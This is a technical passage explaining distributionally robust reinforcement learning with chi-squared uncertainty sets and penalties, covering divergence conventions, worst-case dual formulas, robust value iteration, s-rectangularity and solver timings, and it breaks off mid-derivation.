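# Distributionally robust reinforcement learning with chi-squared uncertainty sets and penalties

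## Which models lie inside a chi-squared ball?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which action to take in each state of its environment so as to collect as much reward as possible. The rule it learns is a policy. After each action, the agent receives a reward and moves to a next state, and the transition model gives the probabilities of the possible next states. The return is the sum of the rewards. In many problems a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, so that later rewards count for less. A policy's value function gives its expected return from each starting state.

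An agent often trains in a simulator, or on data from one environment, and then acts in another where the transition probabilities are somewhat different. A policy that was optimal in training can do badly there. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning looks instead for the policy with the highest expected return under the worst transition model in a set of plausible ones. A policy's expected return under that worst model is its robust value, and its robust value function gives this number for every starting state. A chi-squared ball is one such set. It contains the models whose chi-squared divergence, a measure of difference between probability distributions, from a reference model is below a fixed limit.

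Setting up a robust problem therefore requires deciding in advance which transition models the policy must withstand. The usual approach starts from the nominal model P0, which holds the transition probabilities of the simulator or data source, and includes every model close enough to it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a monograph on sample-size theory, describes this uncertainty set by its shape, determined by a measure of difference between probability distributions, and its size, determined by a radius.

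Here the measure comes from the family of f-divergences. Take a state s and an action a, and let P0(s′) and P(s′) be the probabilities that the nominal model and some rival model give to the next state s′. Pick a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The f-divergence of P from P0 is

D_f(P‖P0) = Σ P0(s′) · f( P(s′) / P0(s′) ),

with the sum over next states. The function f puts a charge on every ratio P/P0 that departs from 1, and the nominal probabilities weight the charges. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021) counted sets of this kind as the most frequently used ones in the field. Setting f(t) = (t−1)² gives the chi-squared divergence:

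χ²(P‖P0) = Σ (P(s′) − P0(s′))² / P0(s′).

Each term in the chi-squared divergence is the squared change in a next state's probability divided by its nominal probability. Changing the probability by 0.05 adds 0.005 to the divergence if the nominal probability is 0.5, and 0.25 if it is 0.01. The divergence also equals the variance of the ratio P/P0 under the nominal model, which is why variances appear in the formulas for computing the worst case.

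*The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the ball at a state-action pair as the set of all distributions P over next states with χ²(P‖P0) ≤ σ. The full uncertainty set is the product of these balls over all pairs. The adversary, an imaginary opponent who picks the worst model, can therefore choose any distribution in the ball at each pair, regardless of its choices at the others. This independence is called rectangularity.

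### Conventions that change the numbers

The same radius can describe different sets in different papers, because some define the chi-squared divergence with a factor of ½. Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use the family f_k(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1)/(k(k−1)), which at k = 2 equals ½(t−1)². Their divergence is half the one above, so their radius of 0.01 corresponds to σ = 0.02. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, state that their version has no factor ½. When a paper doesn't state its convention, the reader can usually infer it from the formulas, where the radius ρ appears as 1+ρ without the ½ and as 1+2ρ with it. The sample bound in *Distributionally Robust Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces* (2023) has 1+2ρ, the form with the ½.

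The order of the arguments matters more, because the divergence is not symmetric. The version above has the nominal probability in the denominator, and the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) calls the resulting ball a Pearson set. It calls the ball with the rival model's probabilities in the denominators a Neyman set. The two sets allow different next states, as a later calculation will show.

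The notation also varies between papers. Shi and colleagues write σ for the radius and ρ for the divergence, as do Wang, Zou and Wang (2024) in *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis*. Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023) write ρ for the radius in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*. From here on, σ is the radius for the divergence defined without the factor of one half and with the nominal probability in the denominator.

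### How far an event can move

Suppose the nominal model gives probability p to some event, say that a robot's wheel slips, and a rival model gives it probability q. Both outcomes, slip and no slip, change by the same amount, so

χ² = (q−p)²/p + (q−p)²/(1−p) = (q−p)² / (p(1−p)).

The rival model lies in the ball when its chi-squared divergence from the nominal model is at most σ. The adversary can therefore raise the event's probability as high as p + √(σp(1−p)), capped at 1. The formula also holds when there are many next states. To raise the total probability of a group of them, the adversary does best to multiply every probability in the group by one factor and all the others by another, and the divergence then has the same formula as with two outcomes.

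With σ = 0.25, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.75, 0.01 to about 0.06, and 0.0001 to about 0.005. The rarest event gains the least probability but increases by the largest multiple, roughly fiftyfold compared with sixfold at 0.01. For small p the multiple grows like √(σ/p). Under the convention that puts a factor of ½ in the divergence, a radius of 0.25 means σ = 0.5, and 0.01 can then rise to 0.08.

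The adversary can also lower the probability of a next state, and it can remove one of nominal probability p entirely once σ reaches p/(1−p). For example, σ = 0.25 is enough to remove any next state with nominal probability up to 0.2. Lu and colleagues need to prevent this because their theory of long-run average reward requires states that can reach each other in the nominal model to remain able to do so in every model in the set. In the notation used here, their condition is that σ is less than the smallest positive nominal probability.

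Once σ reaches (1−p)/p, the ball contains a model in which an event of nominal probability p is certain. This threshold is 1 for p = 0.5, 99 for p = 0.01 and 9,999 for p = 0.0001. No single radius is large enough to include every distribution for every nominal model, so σ ranges over all positive numbers. By contrast, total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. It never exceeds 1, so a total variation ball of radius 1 contains every distribution.

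### Next states that the nominal model rules out

At p = 0 the term √(σp(1−p)) is zero for every σ. The definition of the divergence leads to the same result. Suppose P0(s′) = 0 and a rival model gives s′ a probability x > 0. The corresponding term in the divergence then has a zero denominator. The standard convention is to replace that zero with a small ε and let ε shrink, which makes (x−ε)²/ε grow without limit. The divergence is therefore infinite, and no finite σ admits the rival model. Huang and colleagues include this in the definition itself. Lu and colleagues sum only over next states that the nominal model can produce, and separately require that the rival model use no others.

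If a transition is deterministic, P0 gives probability 1 to one next state and 0 to all others. Any model in the ball must also give 0 to those other states, so the ball contains only P0, whether σ is 0.25 or 1,000,000.

Lu and colleagues' definition separately requires a model to give zero probability to any state that has zero probability under the nominal model, and this condition is easy to omit in code. If a program only skips those states in the sum, a model that diverts a share x of a deterministic transition has a computed divergence of just x². At σ = 0.25, the adversary could then send half of that transition's probability to any other states, and the resulting set is no longer a chi-squared ball.

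The restriction also applies when the nominal model comes from data. Shi and colleagues estimate it by counting how often each next state appears in N draws. A next state with probability 0.0001 is missing from 100 draws about 99% of the time. When it is missing, the ball around the estimate excludes it, although the ball around the true nominal model would let its probability rise to 0.005.

### Deterministic simulators

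Many physics simulators compute exactly one next state from each state and action. Every chi-squared ball around such a simulator contains only the simulator's own model, so the robust value function equals the ordinary one. Training with σ = 0.25 therefore has the same optimal policy as training without robustness.

The mismatches that motivate distributionally robust reinforcement learning, however, lie outside the ball. Xu and colleagues list mass, friction, sensor noise, floor terrain and obstacles as things that a mobile robot's simulator may model inaccurately. If the real friction is slightly higher than the simulated friction, the robot stops a millimetre short, at a position that has probability zero in the simulator.

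A three-state test problem from Lu and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. State 0 gives no reward, and under either action the chain stays there with probability p and otherwise moves to state 1 or state 2. From states 1 and 2, every transition is deterministic and leads to 1 or 2, and the better action gives a reward of 1 per step. At their chi-squared radius, the adversary can only delay the exit from state 0, so the worst-case long-run average reward is still 1. Their total variation radius is 0.1, which lets the adversary send a tenth of the transitions from states 1 and 2 back to state 0 and raise the probability of staying there by 0.1. The chain then spends a fraction 0.1/(1−p) of its time in state 0, so the worst-case average reward falls to 0.875 at p = 0.2 and to 0.5 at p = 0.8.

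The modeller can keep the chi-squared ball but change its centre by mixing noise into the simulator's transitions, so that every next state of concern has positive nominal probability. If the noise gives a bad next state probability 0.01, the adversary can raise it to about 0.06 at radius σ = 0.25. For a continuous quantity such as position, suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s. A rival model with the same noise and a mean shifted by d has χ² = exp(d²/s²) − 1, so the ball contains shifts up to s·√log(1+σ), which is 0.47s at σ = 0.25. To cover an error of one millimetre at that radius, the modeller has to add noise with a standard deviation of about 2.1 millimetres. Increasing the radius helps little, since even at σ = 100 the ball only contains shifts up to 2.1s.

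The noise extends the nominal model's support only in the directions in which it spreads. It also makes the nominal model noisier than the simulator, so the policy may lose return even without an adversary. Some theory instead assumes that the nominal model gives every next state positive probability, as *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (2022) does for its Kullback–Leibler set, which has the same support restriction.

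Another response is to reverse the order of the two distributions in the divergence, which gives the Neyman ball. A model that moves a share x of a deterministic transition's probability to other next states then has divergence x/(1−x), so σ = 0.25 allows up to one fifth of the probability to move to any next states. The restriction is also reversed, so no model in the Neyman ball can give zero probability to a next state that the nominal model allows. The 2024 survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* lists a use of this set in data-driven dynamic programming, but the reinforcement learning papers above that specify their chi-squared set all use the Pearson order.

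The most common reply is to use a different distance, and here it helps to see what each of the alternatives charges for.

### Total variation, Kullback–Leibler and Wasserstein sets

Total variation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence are also f-divergences, with f(t) = ½|t−1| and f(t) = t log t. Putting probability x on a next state outside the nominal support adds x · lim_{t→∞} f(t)/t to the divergence. This limit is infinite for chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler, so both exclude such states. For total variation the limit is ½, and removing the same probability from other states adds another x/2. The total is x, so a total variation ball of radius x lets the adversary move probability x to any state.

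The same limit appears in *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015), which gives the upper end of an f-divergence's range as f(0) plus the limit. This sum is 1 for total variation but infinite for chi-squared, so the paper's sharp bound implies that no constant multiple of the total variation distance is an upper bound on the chi-squared divergence.

In the other direction there are caps, and both take a line to prove. Total variation is half the nominal average of |P/P0 − 1|, and an average absolute value never exceeds the root of the average square, so

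TV ≤ ½√χ².

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of log(P/P0) under the rival model P. The average of P/P0 under P is 1 + χ², and since the logarithm is concave, the average of the logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

KL ≤ log(1 + χ²).

Every chi-squared ball of radius σ therefore lies inside a total variation ball of radius ½√σ and inside a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius log(1+σ). For σ = 0.25, these radii are 0.25 and about 0.22. The table gives the highest probability that an event can have in each of the three balls.

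| Nominal probability | Chi-squared, σ = 0.25 | Kullback–Leibler, radius 0.22 | Total variation, radius 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The chi-squared, Kullback–Leibler and total variation sets allow similar changes to an event with nominal probability one half, but very different changes to a rare event. Total variation limits the change in an event's probability almost regardless of its nominal probability. Kullback–Leibler does depend on the nominal probability, but only through the logarithm of the ratio between the new and nominal probabilities, so it allows much larger increases from small probabilities than chi-squared does.

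That is also why the Kullback–Leibler inequality has no converse. If an event's probability rises from one in a million under the nominal model to 0.01, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.08, well inside the ball in the table, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100. If the nominal probability is one in a hundred million instead, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is still only 0.13, but the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000. So no chi-squared ball, however large, contains a given Kullback–Leibler ball for every nominal model. Considering only two outcomes loses no generality, since *On Pairs of f-divergences and their Joint Range* (2010) proves that two-point distributions essentially determine which pairs of values two f-divergences can take together.

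When no ratio P/P0 is far from 1, the chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler sets differ little. *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (2024) bounds a broad class of f-divergences above and below by multiples of χ² that depend on the likelihood ratios. If every ratio lies between ½ and 2, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is between χ²/4 and χ², and it is close to χ²/2 when the ratios are all very close to 1. The choice between the two sets therefore matters mainly for rare next states.

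Wasserstein sets, by contrast, require a distance between states. They measure a change in the transition distribution by the probability moved multiplied by how far it moves (or by a power of that distance). Around a deterministic transition, a Wasserstein ball of radius 1 millimetre contains every deterministic transition that ends within a millimetre of the simulated one, which is what the friction example needs. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) motivates the choice partly by the outcomes that a Kullback–Leibler ball leaves out. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the Wasserstein ball as a canonical formulation, and *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) derives policy gradients for it.

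If no two states are more than a distance D apart, a chi-squared ball lies inside a Wasserstein ball of radius ½D√σ, because no probability has to move further than D. The reverse again fails, because a Wasserstein ball can include models that put probability on states where the nominal model puts none.

In Huang and colleagues' formulas, the worst case under total variation depends on the lowest value anywhere in the state space, and under Wasserstein it requires a search over the whole state space for each nominal next state. The learner must therefore know something about states it may never have seen. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, give this as their reason for preferring chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler sets, and write that rarely visited states do not affect these. Taken literally, that is too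 strong, since a chi-squared adversary can make a state with nominal probability 1 in 10,000 fifty times as likely. It does hold for states the nominal model never visits, because no model in these sets can reach them.

Huang and colleagues also warn that equal radii do not necessarily describe comparable perturbations. Lu and colleagues' experiment is an example. They use radius 0.1 for both total variation and Wasserstein, with every pair of distinct states at distance 1 and the distances squared. The total variation adversary can therefore move a tenth of the probability, while the Wasserstein adversary can move a hundredth.

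### When the chi-squared ball is a sensible description

The chi-squared ball fits best when the possible next states are known but their probabilities are uncertain. The clearest example is sampling error. If an event's probability p is estimated from n draws, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). A ball of radius σ allows the probability to shift by up to √(σp(1−p)), which is √(σn) standard errors whether the event is common or rare. With a radius of 0.25, the largest shift equals one standard error from four draws.

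*Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) makes this match formal by turning a divergence ball around observed frequencies into an approximate confidence set for the true probabilities, with a radius that shrinks like 1/n. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) gives the same construction and notes that it does not work for total variation, because its f has a kink at 1. The guarantee is for large samples and assumes that every possible next state appears in the data.

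A chi-squared ball also suits changes in the probabilities of outcomes the nominal model already allows. Xu and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues both test on the Gambler's Problem, in which a gambler stakes money on coin flips and the chance of heads is uncertain. For a fair coin and σ = 0.25, the ball contains every coin with a chance of heads between 0.25 and 0.75. Ghosh and colleagues also use Frozen Lake, a grid world on ice. In its usual slippery version, each move goes in the intended direction or to either side with probability one third, and a ball with the same σ lets any one of these probabilities rise to about 0.57. Without slipping, moves are deterministic and the ball contains only the nominal model.

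The ball poorly describes faults that the simulator does not model, small displacements in a continuous state, and rare events that might become common. If an event has nominal probability 0.0001 but could plausibly reach 0.1, the ball needs a radius σ of about 100 to include that case. With that radius, the adversary can also make any next state of nominal probability 0.01 or more certain to occur.

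## How is the worst case inside the ball computed?

The robust value of a policy is its expected discounted return under the worst model in the uncertainty set. A model specifies a distribution for every state-action pair, so finding the worst one looks like a single enormous minimisation. Rectangularity breaks it into small ones, because the adversary can treat the values of the next states as given and, at each pair separately, pick the distribution with the lowest expected value. The best achievable robust values then satisfy a robust version of the Bellman equation, which Shi and colleagues write as

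Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · min Σ P(s′)V(s′), with V(s) = max Q(s,a) over actions a.

Here Q(s,a), the Q-value, is the robust value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and the minimum runs over the ball at (s, a). Apart from that minimum, the equation is ordinary dynamic programming. Computing the minimum directly means optimizing over one probability per next state, and an algorithm has to do this for every state-action pair at every iteration. For the chi-squared ball, duality reduces this problem to a search over one number.

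### Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation

Let w(s′) = P(s′)/P0(s′) be the factor by which the adversary multiplies each nominal probability, and let E and Var be the mean and variance under the nominal model. The adversary minimises E[wV] subject to three constraints:

- the new probabilities sum to 1, so E[w] = 1;
- the divergence stays within the radius, so E[(w−1)²] ≤ σ;
- no probability is negative, so w ≥ 0.

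The problem has a closed-form solution if we leave out the constraint w ≥ 0 for the moment. Since w has mean 1,

E[wV] = E[V] + E[(w−1)(V−E[V])].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term cannot be lower than minus the product of the two root mean squares. The root mean square of w−1 is at most √σ, and that of V−E[V] is the standard deviation of V. Therefore

E[wV] ≥ E[V] − √(σ · Var[V]).

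The adversary reaches this bound by making w−1 a negative multiple of V−E[V] and spending the whole budget:

P(s′) = P0(s′) · (1 − √σ · (V(s′) − E[V]) / √Var[V]).

Next states worth more than average lose probability and those worth less gain it, in proportion to their distance from the average.

For example, an action might lead to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and a state worth 0 with probability 0.1. The mean and variance are both 9. At σ = 0.25, the adversary multiplies the probability of the bad outcome by 1 + 0.5 · 9/3 = 2.5, from 0.1 to 0.25, and the worst-case value is 9 − √(0.25 · 9) = 7.5. At σ = 9, the worst-case value is 9 − 9 = 0 because the adversary makes the bad outcome certain.

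The loss grows with the square root of the radius, so small balls cause larger losses than one might expect. At σ = 0.01 the action loses 0.3, and at σ = 0.0025 it still loses 0.15.

### Why the values need a cap

At σ = 16 the same formula gives 9 − 12 = −3, although neither outcome is worth less than 0. This value corresponds to probabilities of −0.3 for the good outcome and 1.3 for the bad one, which are allowed only because the formula leaves out the constraint w ≥ 0. At σ = 0.25 leaving it out did not change the result.

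The constraint starts to matter when the probability of the most valuable next state reaches zero. From the expression for P(s′), this happens when σ exceeds

Var[V] / (max V − E[V])²,

where the maximum runs over next states that the nominal model can produce. In the example the threshold is 9/1² = 9. If the probabilities are the other way round, with a rare good outcome of probability 0.01 and value 10 and otherwise nothing, the threshold is only about 0.01. Non-negativity therefore matters most where good outcomes are rare, as in tasks with a single distant reward.

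To restore the constraint, choose a clipping level α and let [V]_α be the values after lowering everything above α to α. For any genuine distribution P in the ball,

E_P[V] ≥ E_P[[V]_α] ≥ E[[V]_α] − √(σ · Var[[V]_α]).

The first inequality holds because capping only lowers values and P has no negative probabilities. The second is the earlier bound, applied to the capped values. Every α therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case, and the best of these bounds turns out to be exact:

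worst case = max over α of { E[[V]_α] − √(σ · Var[[V]_α]) }.

To see why, we can raise α from the lowest value until the adversary's best response to the capped values gives probability zero to every next state at the cap. That response is a valid probability distribution and puts no probability on the states whose values the cap lowered, so both inequalities become equalities. If α reaches the highest value before this happens, the cap has no effect and the uncapped formula was already correct. Shi and colleagues state the result as a strong duality lemma, taken from a 2005 paper by Iyengar, and search for α between the lowest and highest values.

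The 10-or-0 example doesn't show the effect of the cap, because with two outcomes the uncapped formula gives the worst case until it reaches the floor. Suppose instead that the next state is worth 10, 5 or 0 with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The mean is 5, the variance is 5 and the threshold is 0.2. At σ = 1 the uncapped formula gives 5 − √5 ≈ 2.76, but only by assigning the best outcome a probability of −0.12. The best cap is α ≈ 6.2, which gives a worst case of about 3.04. The adversary removes the best outcome and assigns probabilities of about 0.61 to the outcome worth 5 and 0.39 to the outcome worth 0.

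Without the cap, a program is somewhat too pessimistic and, more seriously, value iteration may not converge. The convergence argument below requires the adversary's choice to be a probability distribution. If it has negative entries, an update can magnify errors in the values. In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) raise a related objection to a fast method that Derman, Geist and Mannor published in 2021. They object that its worst-case "probabilities" may be negative or fail to sum to 1, so its policies can be too conservative.

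### The same dual with a single threshold

Many papers write the dual in another form:

worst case = sup over η of { η − √(1+σ) · √E[(η−V)₊²] },

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The proof is again short. For any η and any P in the ball, η − E_P[V] = E[w(η−V)], which is at most E[w(η−V)₊] because w is never negative. Cauchy–Schwarz bounds this by √E[w²] · √E[(η−V)₊²], and E[w²] is at most 1+σ because w has mean 1 and variance at most σ.

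This form gives the worst-case distribution in one expression, with or without an active cap:

P(s′) = P0(s′) · (η − V(s′))₊ / E[(η−V)₊].

The worst-case distribution gives zero probability to any next state whose value is at least the best η. When the cap is active, the best η equals the best α. Otherwise, it is E[V] + √(Var[V]/σ), which is above every next-state value. In the 10-or-0 example at σ = 0.25, the best η is 9 + 3/0.5 = 15, and the formula gives 15 − √1.25 · √45 = 7.5, as before.

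The positive part enforces the constraint w ≥ 0. Without it, the supremum over η equals the uncapped formula E[V] − √(σ·Var[V]), which allows negative probabilities. Omitting it is an easy mistake because the two versions agree whenever the radius is below the threshold.

Lu and colleagues give the dual for their family of divergences f_k in terms of the exponent k/(k−1). For chi-squared, k = 2 and the exponent is also 2, hence the square inside the root. The penalised problem has a different dual, which the next section derives.

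Which form to use is mostly a matter of convenience. The η objective is concave, so any standard one-dimensional optimiser will do. The α objective need not be concave, but it rises to its maximum and then falls, so bisection works on it too. Its slope changes sign where

(α − E[[V]_α]) / √Var[[V]_α] = 1/√σ,

and the left-hand side never decreases as α grows.

### Distributionally robust value iteration

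Because the minimum reduces to a formula, the algorithm is short. Shi and colleagues call it distributionally robust value iteration. It takes as input a simulator, a radius σ, a number N of draws per state-action pair and a number T of iterations.

1. At each pair, draw N next states from the simulator and estimate the nominal probabilities P̂0 by the observed frequencies.
2. Set Q(s,a) = 0 everywhere.
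3. Compute V(s) as the largest Q(s,a) over actions.
4. At each pair, set Q(s,a) to r(s,a) + γ · max over α of { E[[V]_α] − √(σ·Var[[V]_α]) }, taking the mean and variance under P̂0.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until T iterations are complete.
6. In each state, return the action with the largest Q(s,a).

A planner who knows the nominal model can skip step 1. If the model comes from samples, the algorithm solves the robust problem around the estimate rather than the true nominal model. A later section covers how many samples make the difference small.

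Robust value iteration converges at the same rate as ordinary value iteration. Suppose two sets of values differ by at most δ at every state. Their expected values under any distribution differ by at most δ, so their lowest expected values over the ball do too. Discounting reduces this difference to at most γδ. Each iteration therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, regardless of the radius or the number of states.

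With rewards between 0 and 1, the initial error is at most 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, every Q(s,a) is within 0.01 of its limit after at most 917 iterations. An error of ε in Q can leave the greedy policy's robust value up to 2ε/(1−γ) below the best, so guaranteeing a policy within 0.01 of the best takes about 1,440 iterations. For problems with a finite horizon, Xu and colleagues apply the same kind of update once per time step, working backwards from the last step, instead of iterating to convergence.

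The update for a state-action pair starts by sorting the possible next states by value and keeping running totals of P0, P0·V and P0·V². These totals give the mean and variance for a cap at any position, so one pass through the list finds the two neighbouring values that the best α lies between. Solving a quadratic equation then gives α. With k possible next states, this takes on the order of k log k steps, most of them for sorting. When the reward depends only on the state and action, all pairs can share one sorted list of states, so a full iteration over S states and A actions takes on the order of S²A steps, the same as without robustness.

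Policy iteration is the main alternative. It computes the exact robust value of one fixed policy, switches to the greedy action in each state, and repeats until the policy stops changing. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any compact uncertainty set, including the chi-squared ball, the number of rounds is at most proportional to SA · log(1−γ)/log γ. At γ = 0.99 the logarithmic factor is about 460. The paper's tests used other balls, on four standard benchmarks with up to 256 states, and policy iteration stopped after a few dozen rounds at most.

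The bound assumes an exact evaluation of each policy, which is possible for balls with flat faces. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) show in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L_∞ Robust MDPs* that, for a fixed discount factor, policy iteration solves the L_∞ case in a number of arithmetic steps that depends only on the numbers of states and actions. The May 2026 paper extends this to L_1 balls. For the round 2-norm ball, it proves that deciding whether a value reaches a given threshold is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, which asks whether a sum of square roots of integers reaches a given integer. That problem had no known polynomial-time algorithm when the paper appeared.

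A chi-squared ball around a uniform nominal distribution is a 2-norm ball, so the worst-case values over it involve the same kinds of square roots. Only exact answers are difficult to compute, and value iteration still reaches any accuracy a user is likely to want.

### One budget shared by the actions of a state

So far the adversary has had a separate budget for every action. It can make all the actions in a state bad at the same time, although the agent takes only one of them. Rectangularity by state, usually written s-rectangularity, removes this excess. The adversary still treats each state independently, but it has one budget κ for the state and must divide it among the actions:

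Σ over actions a of χ²(P_a‖P0_a) ≤ κ.

The adversary divides κ among the actions knowing the policy's probabilities for each action but not which action the agent will draw, which gives the agent a reason to randomise. Suppose a state offers two actions, each with the 10-or-0 next state from before, and κ = 0.25. If the agent always takes one action, the adversary puts all of κ on it and the value is 7.5. If the agent picks each action with probability 1/2, the adversary does best by putting 0.125 on each, which lowers the value by 3 · √0.125 ≈ 1.06 to about 7.94. With ten such actions picked with equal probability, the value rises to about 8.53.

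The agent may even do best by sometimes choosing a worse action. If the second action's reward is 0.2 lower in both outcomes, the best policy still chooses it about 45% of the time, because concentrating on the better action would let the adversary use its whole budget against that action. When each action has its own budget, by contrast, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

A random policy leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, as Grand-Clément (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. This may be hard to justify when the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments.

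Ho and colleagues expect a shared budget to make the policy less conservative and typically to improve its performance, for example when the ball comes from data. How much it helps depends on the size of κ. In the two-action example, a shared budget of 0.5 gives the adversary a larger set to choose from than two separate budgets of 0.25. With the shared budget, the best mixed policy has value 7.5, the same as with separate budgets, and a deterministic policy gets only about 6.88.

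Rectangularity of one kind or the other is hard to avoid. Without it, evaluating even one fixed policy is NP-hard in general. A 2024 result that Ho and colleagues cite shows that the two kinds of rectangularity are essentially the only structures that allow dynamic programming without restrictions on the rewards.

### Computing the update with a shared budget

When each action has its own budget, the algorithm solves one small problem per action and takes the best result. A shared budget links the actions, so the update must find the best mixture of actions and the adversary's best division of the budget together. *Robust Phi-Divergence MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2022) separates the actions again by using the minimax theorem to swap the maximization over mixtures with the minimization over the adversary's choices. The value of the state is then the lowest number β such that the adversary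 can push the expected value of every action to β or below without exceeding the shared budget κ.

The algorithm finds β by bisection. For each trial β it computes, action by action, the smallest divergence that brings that action's expected value down to β, and it adds these costs up. If the total is more than κ, β is too low. While no cap is active, the chi-squared cost is the earlier formula solved for the radius,

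(E[V] − β)² / Var[V],

and zero if the mean is already below β. In the example the two costs add up to 2(9−β)²/9, and setting this equal to 0.25 gives β ≈ 7.94 again. When non-negativity does matter, the 2022 paper sorts the next states and splits the problem into S+1 quadratic ones, each with an analytical solution. This gives an exact cost in on the order of S log S steps. Updating all the states takes on the order of S²A log S steps, times a logarithmic factor for the accuracy of the bisection. The paper puts a general interior-point solver at S^4.5·A.

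In the 2022 timings on random chi-squared problems, one cost calculation with 3,000 states took 0.17 milliseconds, while the commercial solver MOSEK took 153 milliseconds. A complete update with 300 states and 300 actions took 26 milliseconds, while MOSEK took 1,909.

The 2026 paper times complete runs of robust value iteration. Its algorithm handles 2-norm balls with any positive weights, and the weights 1/√P0 turn such a ball into a chi-squared ball. But the experiments use equal weights, so the times in the table are only indirect evidence of how long the chi-squared case takes. All runs use a discount factor of 0.99, a stopping threshold of 10⁻⁵ and a single processor thread.

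| Problem | Ho and colleagues, seconds | MOSEK, seconds | Gurobi, seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, 10 states, 10 actions | 0.43 | 21.6 | 15.3 |
| Random, 50 states, 50 actions | 38.9 | 1,274 | 1,429 |
| Random, 100 states, 100 actions | 590 | 10,014 | 12,098 |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 grid | 0.19 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Taxi | 626 | 16,072 | 26,030 |

A third solver, CPLEX, exceeded the time limit on the largest random problems and had numerical problems on Taxi. On the random problem with 100 states and 100 actions, the specialised algorithms were slowest with the 2-norm ball, out of the four balls in the study. They took 104 seconds with the 1-norm ball and 547 seconds with the Kullback–Leibler ball.

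The 2026 paper's weighted 2-norm update is about 33 times as fast as MOSEK at 50 states and 50 actions, but only 17 times as fast at 100 of each. The paper bounds the update's running time on the order of S³A, so doubling both numbers should multiply the time by 16, close to the measured factor of 15. The 2022 method for chi-squared has a better bound, on the order of S²A log S, and its speedup over MOSEK on complete updates grew from 57-fold at 100 states and actions to 74-fold at 300. The older method therefore looks like the better choice for a large problem with a chi-squared ball, although neither paper compares the two directly.

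## How does a penalty weight replace the ball?

With a ball, the adversary can choose any transition model whose chi-squared divergence from the nominal model is at most the radius σ. A penalty removes this limit and instead adds λ times the divergence to the objective the adversary minimizes, where λ is the penalty weight. A larger λ keeps the adversary closer to the nominal model and so makes it weaker.

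Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation*, adopted this form because stochastic gradient methods, which update a solution from one sample at a time, run into unbounded gradients on the dual of the problem with a ball. The penalised dual, which the learning algorithms in a later section use, has bounded gradients. Yang and colleagues call their version the penalised robust MDP, where MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard model of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) calls it the soft robust MDP, and *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* (Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar, 2024) calls it the robust φ-regularised MDP.

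### The penalised value function

For a policy π and a starting state s, Yang and colleagues define the penalised robust value as

V_λ^π(s) = min over P of E[ Σ γ^t · ( r(s_t,a_t) + λγ · χ²(P‖P0) ) ],

where the sum runs over time steps t and the divergence is the one at the pair (s_t, a_t). The penalty has a plus sign because the adversary wants the total to be low, so adding the divergence to the total makes large departures unattractive.

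The best penalised values satisfy a Bellman equation that differs from the one for the ball only inside the minimum:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · min over P of { Σ P(s′)V(s′) + λ·χ²(P‖P0) }, with V(s) = max Q(s,a) over actions a.

The γ in front of the penalty discounts it along with the next state's value, which keeps the equation simple. If a paper uses the penalty λ′·χ² without the γ, its weight corresponds to λ = λ′/γ here. If it also defines the divergence with a factor of ½, the corresponding weight is λ = λ′/(2γ).

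Yang and colleagues prove that each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, for any λ, so value iteration converges as fast as it does with a ball. The argument is the same as before, since the penalty does not depend on the values and cancels when two updates are compared. Zhang and colleagues allow the adversary to change the model at every time step and prove that it gains nothing by doing so, because one fixed model attains the minimum. Some deterministic policy is also optimal. Their framework includes the ball as a penalty that is zero inside the radius and infinite outside it.

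### Mean minus a multiple of the variance

With w = P/P0, E and Var as in the previous section, the adversary minimises E[wV] + λE[(w−1)²] subject to E[w] = 1 and w ≥ 0. Leaving out w ≥ 0 for the moment, we can complete the square:

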